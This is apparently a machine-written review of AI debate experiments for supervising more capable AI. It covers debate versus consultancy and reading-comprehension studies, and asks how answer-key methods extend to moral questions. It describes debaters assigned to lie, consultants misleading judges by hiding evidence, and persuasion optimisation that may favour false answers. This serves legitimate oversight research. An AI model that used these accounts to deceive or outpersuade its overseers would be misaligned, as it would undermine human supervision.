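# What AI debate experiments on questions with known answers imply for moral questions

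## AI debate and why its experiments use questions with known answers

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks one answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Since 2022 researchers have tested it mostly on questions whose answers they already knew. Some found that debate makes judges more accurate, and others found no gain. The inventors also hoped to use debate on moral questions, for which nobody has a list of correct answers. It is unclear how far results on questions about, say, the plot of a short story apply to moral questions.

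Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people score or rank a model's outputs, and the training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. A person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one. But some answers contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the training then only teaches the model to sound truthful. Methods of supervising systems more knowledgeable or capable than their supervisors are called scalable oversight. In debate, a second AI system tries to find the flaw and show it to the judge. If the alleged flaw is not real, the first system can show that too.

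### The game

In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its chance of winning. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself, as they did with Go programs. Once the model has learned to win, they could ask it for its opening answer and skip the debate.

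Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further answer, Bob wins. The debaters have followed one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. The reasoning is that if Alice is a strong debater, she would have chosen a different line if it could beat Bali, so this exchange is evidence about all the exchanges that did not happen. That inference fails when the debaters are weak.

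AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The debaters are rewarded only for winning, not for telling the truth. If the claim holds, a false opening answer gives the opponent an easy win, so the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If it fails, the same training produces skilled liars, and Irving and colleagues admit that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They offer a theorem from complexity theory about idealised judges who never make mistakes, but they treat the claim itself as an empirical question for each setting. They do state without qualification that the judge must have something to check. For example, two debaters who have seen a coin flip cannot usefully argue about it before a judge who will never see the coin.

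### Consultancy

To show that debate helps, an experimenter must compare it with something else, usually consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single AI system (or a person standing in for one) argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. The experimenter picks the consultant's answer at random, so it is correct half the time.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one person faces one expert who may be unreliable, but the consultant deliberately argues for a false answer half the time. Because the consultant's side is assigned at random, the judge starts with two answers and no reason to favour either, as in debate. Unlike debate, consultancy has no opponent to challenge the expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept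 one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

Consultancy is probably too easy to beat, though. A judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right half the time, no better than chance, while a real chatbot is usually right more often than that. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore concede that consultancy is likely a weak baseline. They also tried open consultancy, from Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. They added open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given unprompted. Double consultancy shows the judge two cases written separately, one for each answer, with no rebuttals. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compare it with debate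 to measure what rebuttal adds.

### Four jobs for the answer key

The 2018 paper contains one small experiment, which shows the whole role of the answer key. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the digit it shows. Two programs saw the image, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. One program claimed the true digit and the other committed to a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the dishonest program commit in advance. When it could change its claim during the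 game, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Irving and colleagues used the labels to determine which program was honest, train the classifier beforehand, score its verdicts, and compare debate with random pixels. Later language experiments have used answer keys in much the same ways.

The debate game as proposed doesn't require either debater to lie, but in experiments one of them has to. Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, partly because human stand-ins might tell the truth out of habit. They reasoned that if the honest side beats every liar, honesty must be the winning strategy. Later work kept this arrangement. The prompts in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) tell each debater that one of two answers is right and the other wrong, and instruct it to argue for its assigned answer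 whether or not it thinks that answer is true. Without an answer key, an experimenter can still assign opposing answers to two debaters, but cannot say which of them is the liar.

Scoring the judge needs a key more directly. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability on each answer and gave them this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally placed on the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42. Ending at 80% on the wrong answer instead gives about −2.42, and declaring 50/50 at the start gives −1. Judges do best, on average, by reporting their real confidence. But p cannot be calculated until somebody has marked one answer as correct. A high score also does not prove that the debate helped, since the judge may have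 known the answer all along. For this reason, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats the judge's prior belief, held before the debate, as essential to measure.

Experimenters can also use known answers to motivate and teach judges. This doesn't require paying for accuracy. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of score, but ranked them on a leaderboard by average score and showed everyone the correct answer after each debate so that judges could learn from their mistakes. They note that a debate system in actual use may offer no such feedback. Motivating and teaching judges is probably the use of known answers that experimenters can most easily do without. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, deliberately selected judges without using the correct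 answers. They cut 30 recruits to 21 based on how much the recruits agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts.

The main comparison of protocols in this literature, debate against consultancy, is based on judge accuracy, which is how often the judge agrees with the answer key. Khan and colleagues distinguish measures that depend on the key from those that don't. A debater's win rate, the share of debates in which the judge chooses its answer, can be computed without a key, and so can a chess-style Elo rating built from win rates. Both measure persuasiveness. To find out whether persuasion favours the truth, they had to rate each debater separately when it defended the correct answer and when it defended the incorrect one. The gap between those ratings measures the truth advantage, the extra chance of winning that comes from being right, and it can't be computed without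 a key.

People write the answer keys even for factual questions. Michael and colleagues asked their judges to find the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so debates over ambiguous questions became partly arguments about what the writer had in mind.

### Value questions from the start

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell explained why debate experiments should begin with questions that have known answers. They would like to apply debate to problems with no other source of truth, because if there were one, models could be trained on it directly. But without one, there is no way to measure whether debate produced the correct answer. They therefore proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. A good test question also has a plausible wrong answer and some facts the judge can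 check, and the debaters should know more about it than the judge. They warned that these requirements conflict with one another, and that the difficulty would grow with "more complex, value-laden questions".

Debate was meant for those harder questions. The stated goal of the 2019 paper is AI that is reliably aligned with human values, and the paper argues that problems on the human side may only show up when people discuss value-laden questions. The 2018 paper listed experiments on moral questions with biased judges as future work, and acknowledged that one could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that a debate over "What should we do?" would have to go into ethics and even metaethics, the study of what moral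 claims are. He also said that testing debate on such questions would still require a source of truth, and he could offer only partial ones, such as a pair of résumés identical except for the applicant's name, where the verdict should not depend on the name.

Irving and Askell suggested that whether debate works depends on the quality of the judge. A strong judge can follow an argument she could not have produced and will drop a bias once someone exposes it, so debate helps her reach better verdicts than she would alone. A weak judge likes having her prejudices confirmed, so the winning strategy is to confirm them, and debate makes her verdicts worse. Debate would then work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it. They call this model "only intuition" and say it could be wrong because the region in between might be very wide, or because the threshold might vary so much from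 question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

If something like the threshold exists, an experimenter uses the answer key to find out which side of it a judge is on. This is routine for factual questions, but no answer key is available for moral questions, and judges may well bring strong prejudices to them.

### Two patients and one bed

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, one aged 35 and the other 70. Two AI systems debate which patient should get the bed, and a doctor judges the debate.

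Part of their dispute is factual, because it concerns how likely each patient is to survive with the bed and without it. The debaters can quote test results and figures for similar patients, and the doctor can check the quotations. A rough answer key is possible here too, because the hospital can compare forecasts with outcomes over many patients. For any single patient, though, it sees only the outcome with the bed or the outcome without it.

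Suppose the debaters settle the numbers and both patients stand to gain equally. The remaining question, whether age should count, is normative. One debater argues that the younger patient has more years of life to lose. The other replies that a hospital should not rank lives by their expected length. The doctor can't resolve this disagreement by checking the medical records. An experimenter could still assign the sides, record the doctor's verdict and count how often each side wins. But to mark one debater as the liar, or to tell the doctor afterwards that she was wrong, the experimenter would have to take a side in the argument.

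The division between the factual part and the normative part is useful but not clean. Irving and Askell caution that values are too entangled with facts about the world for anyone building a machine-learning model to separate the two neatly. The phrase "chance of survival" is a good example, because it doesn't specify how long the patient must survive. If the hospital counts patients who leave alive, the 35-year-old and the 70-year-old may have equal chances. If it counts patients still alive ten years later, the 35-year-old will usually have the better chance, because a 70-year-old is less likely to live another ten years whatever the doctors do. Using the ten-year measure therefore brings age into the calculation before anyone has argued about whether it should count.

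## Reading questions with the passage hidden from the judge

Five studies published between 2022 and 2024 tested debate on the same set of reading questions. Three found that debate made judges more accurate, though one of these found this only when the debaters were human. The other two found no improvement. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, co-wrote four of the five, so the disagreement probably comes from how the experiments worked rather than who ran them.

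### A story and two answers

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Contributors read a whole text before writing questions about it. People answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.4% for the language models of the time. The debate experiments mostly use its short science-fiction stories, which come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books.

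*L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that read long texts, includes a typical question: "Why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?" The four options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he expected to collect a reward along the way, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life and jumped at the adventure. The answer marked correct is the reward, but someone who hasn't read the story can only guess.

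Two groups of readers then tested each question, one with unlimited time to read the text and the other with 45 seconds. The "hard" questions are those that most of the hurried readers got wrong and the unhurried readers got right. Debate experimenters usually take hard questions and cut the four options to two: the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers rated most tempting, called the best distractor. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every unhurried reader chose the marked answer and called the question answerable and unambiguous. So the answer key in these experiments records what careful readers agree on, and the experimenters threw out the questions on which they disagreed.

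Hiding the passage turns these questions into a test of debate, because the debaters can read the story and the judge sees only what they quote from it. The judge may be as clever as the debaters but knows less, like a person supervising an AI system that has read far more than she has. Fiction suits this purpose because general knowledge is little help with an invented plot. Michael and colleagues asked judges for their probabilities before the debate began, and in 91% of debates they started between 45% and 55%, so the debaters had almost no prior belief to overcome.

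### Judges who could skim the story

The two studies that found no gain did not fully hide the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, let each judge see it for 90 seconds. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three extracts from the text. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge who chose their answer if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, because incorrect answers are harder to defend. The released dataset covers 112 texts and contains 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

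The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents if they were right, and they saw the correct answer after each one. Some judges had only the story, some had the story and both sides' extracts, and some had the story, the extracts and the arguments. Clicking on an extract took the judge to its place in the story. Three workers judged each question.

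The extracts helped the judges, but the arguments did not. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both the hurried and the unhurried readers. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both the extracts and the arguments added. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who said they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who hadn't, but there was no significant difference between workers who had read the arguments and those who hadn't.

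Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers didn't reply to each other, so false claims could go unchallenged. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired professional writers to attack the existing arguments. Writers earned a bonus of 20 cents for each judge who chose a correct answer and 75 cents for each who chose an incorrect one. The team recruited 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement with the story in view. Judges could abstain, and the bonuses at first made abstaining the better choice for anyone less than 60% sure.

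Judges with the story and extracts chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time. Adding arguments and counter-arguments gave 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that abstaining was the better choice unless the judge was at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more, but debate still did not help. They chose the right answer 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

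The experimenters checked whether poor writing could explain the result. They read all the arguments on four randomly chosen texts and scored them out of ten, with averages from 7.1 to 7.9. About 90% of counter-arguments for correct answers clearly responded to the opposing argument, as did 85% of those for incorrect answers.

In the same reading, Parrish and colleagues found that when one answer was plainly right, its defender pointed to facts in the story, while the opponent took facts out of context or lied. When a question called for interpretation, such as what mood a story has, the two arguments seemed about equally convincing, and several raters thought the question might be truly debatable. The researchers suspected that such questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult setting for debate. Questions about a story's mood are probably the closest QuALITY gets to questions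 about values, and the correct side's advantage seemed to shrink on them.

### Judges who saw only quotations

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation, and a consultant had twice the space. The software highlighted any text copied exactly from the story, so the judge knew it was genuine. Between rounds the judge could ask questions, state her current probabilities, and either stop or accept a small penalty for another round.

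Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some of the marked answers were arguable or wrong.

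The human result is encouraging but not overwhelming. If the debates were independent, the chance of seeing a gap that large by luck would be about 4%, but they weren't fully independent because several shared a story or a question. The researchers also introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled. They ran partial checks for these problems.

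The judges' scores look worse than their accuracy. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, only slightly better than the −1 they would have scored by declaring 50/50 at the start. Judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, which is worse than declaring 50/50 at the start. Much of the loss came from the penalty for continuing.

Splitting the consultancies by which answer the consultant defended explains the odd result for GPT-4. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because they noticed its clumsy lies but could still doubt its honest arguments. So consultancy looked good with GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving people. That makes consultancy an unstable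 baseline, since its accuracy depends on how well the consultant lies.

Human debaters also won their judges' trust with less evidence, revealing 3.5% of the story in an average debate, compared with 5.8% in an average consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant kept the key evidence from them. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

The remaining two studies used AI models as debaters throughout. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because models failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so he gave each debater a single turn, without sight of the other's argument. Software checked each quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and Radhakrishnan instructed the judge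 to trust only verified quotations. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers. He then used other questions to train the debaters to win and the judge to pick the correct answers. After this training, the judge was right on 77.7% of the 500 questions, while a blind judge trained on the same questions as the judge was right on 67.0%.

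A blind judge should be right about half the time, so 67% is suspiciously high. The wording of the options may give the answer away, or the model may have seen the stories during its original training. Michael and colleagues warned about the second possibility because Project Gutenberg's books are freely available online. In either case, the gain from debate is the 6 to 11 points above the blind judge's score, not the 23 to 28 points above chance.

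Khan and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments with hidden stories. Their best debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. Two copies argued for three rounds, writing simultaneously in each round after reading the earlier ones. The researchers limited each transcript to 900 words because model judges favour longer arguments. Consultants got twice as many words per turn, so that judges read the same amount in either format. Software again verified the quotations. Model judges also tend to favour a debater because of where its argument appears on the page, so they judged each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

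Twenty-one human judges remained after training and selection. In the final test they made 953 judgements on 47 questions over four weeks. They gave a confidence level with each verdict. Unlike the judges in the earlier studies, they were not told whether they were right, because the researchers wanted to limit learning during the test.

Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy, and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers (the naive baseline). Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time in the same three conditions. A GPT-4-Turbo judge with the full story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between the naive baseline and full access for model judges. The human baseline is a bit less reliable because it came from a separate experiment on 24 different questions. But harder questions would not easily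 explain the 28-point gap between that baseline and debate, and human accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across earlier trial runs with different questions and debaters.

The judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. When the researchers discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. In Michael's human debates, by contrast, judges who claimed at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

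### Making debaters persuasive without the key

Khan and colleagues wanted a way of improving debaters that would still work if nobody knew the answers. They therefore aimed at persuasiveness. Their main method, best-of-N sampling, works like this:

1. A debater that has read the story writes N different arguments for its assigned answer, 16 in the final experiments.
2. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which has not read the story, acts as a stand-in for the judge. It sees each argument beside a dummy reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
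3. The stand-in gives a probability that it would vote for the debater.
4. The argument with the highest probability goes into the debate, and the other 15 are discarded.

None of these steps depends on which answer is correct. The researchers also had another model criticise a draft so that the debater could rewrite it, but best-of-N made debaters more persuasive than this did.

They then built 20 debaters from four models, with varying amounts of this optimisation, and matched them against one another on 291 questions. In every match each debater defended both answers to each question, since some answers are easier to defend. The resulting win rates gave each debater an Elo rating. Under the Elo formula, the expected win rate of a debater rated E₁ against one rated E₂ is:

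win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The researchers had not needed the answer key until this point, when they used it to rate each debater's correct and incorrect sides separately. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. The researchers also had copies of the same debater argue against each other on a separate set of 400 questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

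The last result follows from the gap between the two ratings. When a debater faces a copy of itself, both sides are equally skilled. The judge is right exactly when the side with the correct answer wins, so judge accuracy equals that side's win rate. The rating formula gives 50% accuracy for no gap, 64% for a gap of 100 points, and 76% for a gap of 200 points. The model judge's 75.6% accuracy therefore corresponds to a gap of just under 200 points. With human judges, the correct side won 88% of debates.

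Accuracy rose because optimisation increased the correct side's persuasiveness more than the incorrect side's. The likely reason is that a story usually contains better evidence for what happened than for what didn't, and picking the best of 16 drafts tends to pick one with good evidence. The more persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. The stand-in judge's probabilities fit this explanation, since over the three rounds they rose for the correct debater and fell for the incorrect one.

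Consultancy went the other way. Let a be how often the judge accepts a correct consultant's answer, and b how often she accepts an incorrect consultant's answer. Then:

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct consultants and 30% of incorrect ones, so she is right 80% of the time. If optimisation raises these rates to 95% and 60%, her accuracy falls to 67.5%. In the real experiment, more optimisation also raised consultants' win rates, helped the incorrect consultants most, and lowered accuracy. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so optimisation has more room to improve their arguments for false answers.

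Another test supports this. The researchers had a GPT-4-Turbo judge vote several times on the same transcript and took the majority verdict. Accuracy rose by four points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Majority voting cancels random errors but not systematic ones, which the judge repeats on every vote. This suggests that a good consultant misled the judge consistently, while more of the errors in debate were random.

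The main finding calls for some caution, because how persuasive a debater is depends on the judge. When the researchers used a different model to select the arguments, the judge's accuracy dropped and was less closely linked to the debaters' strength. They also showed people debates by two lower-rated debaters, rated 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the best. People judged these debates less accurately than the best debater's, but their results for the two were very similar despite the 139-point gap. So the ratings that model judges produce seem to apply only partly to people. Radhakrishnan saw no strong relation between debater strength and judge accuracy with Claude 2 debaters. He attributed this to the limits of the models at the time, which is possible, but the relation could also be fragile.

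Another problem is that debaters often conceded when Khan and colleagues assigned them the wrong answer, even when the prompt forbade conceding. Concessions make the judge look very accurate, but the same protocol would be useless with a debater willing to deceive. Partly for this reason, the researchers optimised for ratings instead of accuracy, since a debater loses rating points when it concedes. They acknowledge that their results come from models that tended to be honest, and that debate may not work on deceptive ones.

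A developer could use best-of-N sampling on a moral question. The stand-in judge could pick the most persuasive argument for giving the hospital bed to the younger patient as easily as the most persuasive account of Syme's motives. But persuasion helped here only because the correct side gained more from it, and on a moral question nobody could check whether it did.

### Why some studies found a gain

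The studies compared debate with different baselines, which the accuracy figures alone don't show. The table lists these comparisons side by side. For the single-turn study, it uses only the questions whose wrong option had tempted both groups of readers.

| Study | What the judge had without debate | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds with the story, both sides' extracts | 73.3% | 71.7% |
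| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Five minutes with the story, both sides' extracts | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | One consultant's arguments and quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | One consultant's arguments and quotations | 80% | 78% |
| Radhakrishnan, trained judge | The question and two answers | 67.0% | 77.7% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | The question and two answers | 48% | 76% |
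| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The question and two answers | 60% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for finding a gain when Parrish's team had not: their debates could last as long as the judge wanted, their judges could ask questions, and the judges couldn't see the story. Later results allow a rough test of each.

Length looks like the weakest of the three. Extra rounds could plausibly discourage lying, because a debater might have to answer for a lie in the next round. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael's human debates came from judges who stopped after one round. But Radhakrishnan's debaters had one turn each, and his judge still beat the blind one. Khan's model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got markedly worse after that. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were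 equally accurate after one turn and after two. Human judges may make better use of extra rounds than models do, and 44% of the judges who answered a survey by Khan's team thought more than three would be useful. None of these five studies tested whether they were right.

Letting judges question the debaters doesn't explain much either. Khan and colleagues had people judge both fixed transcripts and live debates in which they could ask questions, and accuracy was the same. This surprised the researchers, since questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. When models asked the questions, accuracy went down.

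The debaters' skill affects the comparison with consultancy, but it seems unlikely to explain the split. In Michael's study, accuracy in debate was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with practised human debaters, while accuracy in consultancy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with the humans, although neither difference was statistically significant by itself. Parrish's writers were paid professionals with a strong incentive to win, and their arguments scored well, so it's hard to believe that they were so much worse than Claude 2 in 2023 that the whole effect disappeared.

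Verified quotations can't explain the split on their own, because Parrish's judges had them too. Every extract came from the story, and judges could see it in context with one click. The studies differed in what the comparison group saw. Parrish's studies gave that group the extracts from both sides as well, and found that arguments added nothing for judges who already had the evidence. In the other three studies, the comparison group had either no evidence or only the evidence that one consultant chose to show, so those experiments measured the combined effect of arguments and evidence.

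On this reading the results don't conflict, and the third explanation, access to the text, is mostly right. A judge who can see the evidence gains little from hearing people argue about it. Khan and colleagues also found no general gain in earlier trials where the judge had the same information as the debaters. But none of the five studies gave people identical debates with and without access to the story, so the explanation rests on comparing experiments that differed in several ways at once. The judges in Parrish's study may also have been too hurried to use the arguments, although changing the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds in pilot runs made almost no difference to accuracy.

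### The text behind the answer

Khan and colleagues tested quotation and argument separately while keeping the story hidden from the judge. GPT-4-Turbo served as both debater and judge, and debaters could only quote the story, only argue in their own words, or do both. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue, since a debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. The main experiments allowed both because people find the resulting debates more natural to read.

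This matches the finding by Parrish's team that adding arguments to extracts slightly lowered accuracy for human judges who could see the story. The debaters in these experiments largely served to find relevant passages, though each chose them to support its own answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan's survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. When the researchers read the debates that human judges had got wrong, the most common fault, present in 67% of them, was that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. *L-Eval*, a paper on a different subject, also reports that most QuALITY questions "can be solved by extracting paragraphs from long texts".

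The opponent also helps the judge. Human consultants in Michael's study quoted more of the story than the debaters did, but their judges did worse. Debate helped because a second searcher wanted to find whatever the first had left out. The researchers also think a claim gains weight when an opponent could have refuted it and didn't, which would let a judge rely on some statements without seeing the evidence for them. But refutations in these debates usually ended with a line from the story. Khan and colleagues write that without a way to verify quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

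For the factual part of the dispute over the intensive-care bed, the two patients' medical records are like the hidden passage. They may run to hundreds of pages, which the debaters can read but a doctor with minutes to decide can't. One debater might quote a good kidney test for the 70-year-old, and the other might reply with a heart scan from last year that the first left out. Software could check both quotations against the records, as it did against the stories. Debate could well help the doctor for the same reason that it helped Khan's judges. The records would settle less than a story does, though. Syme exists only in his story, so it settles why he took the mission, while a heart scan only makes a patient's survival more or less likely.

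The hospital may also have a written policy on who gets a bed when there aren't enough. What that policy says about age is a reading question, and debaters could argue it by quoting clauses. But no document contains the answer to whether the policy is fair in the way that a story contains its plot. The debaters could still quote philosophers, court rulings or professional guidelines, and the software could confirm that the quotes were exact. The doctor would then know that someone had written that age should count, but she would still have to decide whether they were right.

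## Tasks where the judge can see all the evidence

Hiding the story from the judge gives debaters an advantage in information. A much more capable AI system would also reason better than its supervisor, so a person with all the same facts could still miss its mistakes. This is often the situation in disputes about values, such as whether age should count in giving out the hospital bed. Some researchers have therefore tested debate with judges who see everything the debaters see and are only less capable. Debate has produced smaller and less reliable gains in these experiments.

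### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the broadest of these tests at Google DeepMind. They doubted that QuALITY alone could show what debate adds, because verified quotations seemed to do most of the work there. A person supervising an advanced AI system may have no tool for verifying what it says. They assembled nine tasks, sampled 128 questions from each, and gave every question one right and one wrong answer. The tasks fall into three families:

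- Reading tasks, where only the debaters see the text. These are QuALITY, BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the debaters can read an expert's explanation of the answer.
- Closed questions, where nobody has a text. These are MMLU (school and college exam questions), GPQA without the explanations, GSM8K (school mathematics, with short programs as the answers), PrOntoQA (logic puzzles), and TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods).
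- One multimodal task, MMMU, with college-level questions that combine text and images. The judge sees the images too.

They used every MMLU subject except business ethics. They left it out, as Khan's team had, because it lacked clearly correct and incorrect answers. Moral questions in general are hard to use in these experiments for the same reason.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small Google model), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater wrote four drafts per turn, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive one.

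When the experimenters assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on the reading tasks and the closed questions. The multimodal result is unclear, because the researchers say in their main text that consultancy was significantly worse than debate, but in an appendix that the difference was not significant on the multimodal tasks. Consultancy is a weak baseline, so the harder test is whether debate beats the judge answering alone.

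On the reading tasks, debate improved the judges' accuracy, except with Gemma 7B. Khan and colleagues also found gains when the passage was hidden from the judge. All four judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

On the closed questions, debate mostly failed to beat the judge alone. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if debate made no difference. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and neither did Gemini 1.5 Pro on the multimodal task, where it was the only judge. The researchers think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger system to supervise. They therefore rely on the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which they say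 suggest "either small or no benefit". That seems a fair reading, but it means the case for debate on closed questions rests on one modest result with GPT-3.5.

The researchers suspect their judges were badly prepared. Developers train models to answer questions directly, and judging a debate is a less familiar task, so some training in judging might help. The researchers did not test this, but they did try one round instead of three, one draft per turn instead of four, worked examples for the judge, and debaters who spoke in turn instead of simultaneously. None of these changes made much difference. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

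### When the AI chooses which answer to defend

Kenton and colleagues scored open consultancy and open debate using sessions they had already run. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had happened to defend the answer it gave. In each debate, they treated the debater defending that answer as the "protagonist", the one who had chosen its side. Gemini's answer was correct on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of the multimodal ones.

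These figures change what judge accuracy means. Let q be the share of questions on which the AI chooses correctly. As before, let a be how often the judge accepts a correct choice and b how often it accepts an incorrect one. Then:

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

With q at one half, this is the formula for ordinary consultancy. With q at 84%, a judge who accepts everything is right 84% of the time but catches no errors. A judge can also become more accurate overall while letting more errors through. Suppose q is still 84%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct choices and 90% of incorrect ones in open consultancy, but 85% and 60% in open debate. Its accuracy is 81.4% in consultancy and 77.8% in debate, although it catches four times as many errors in debate.

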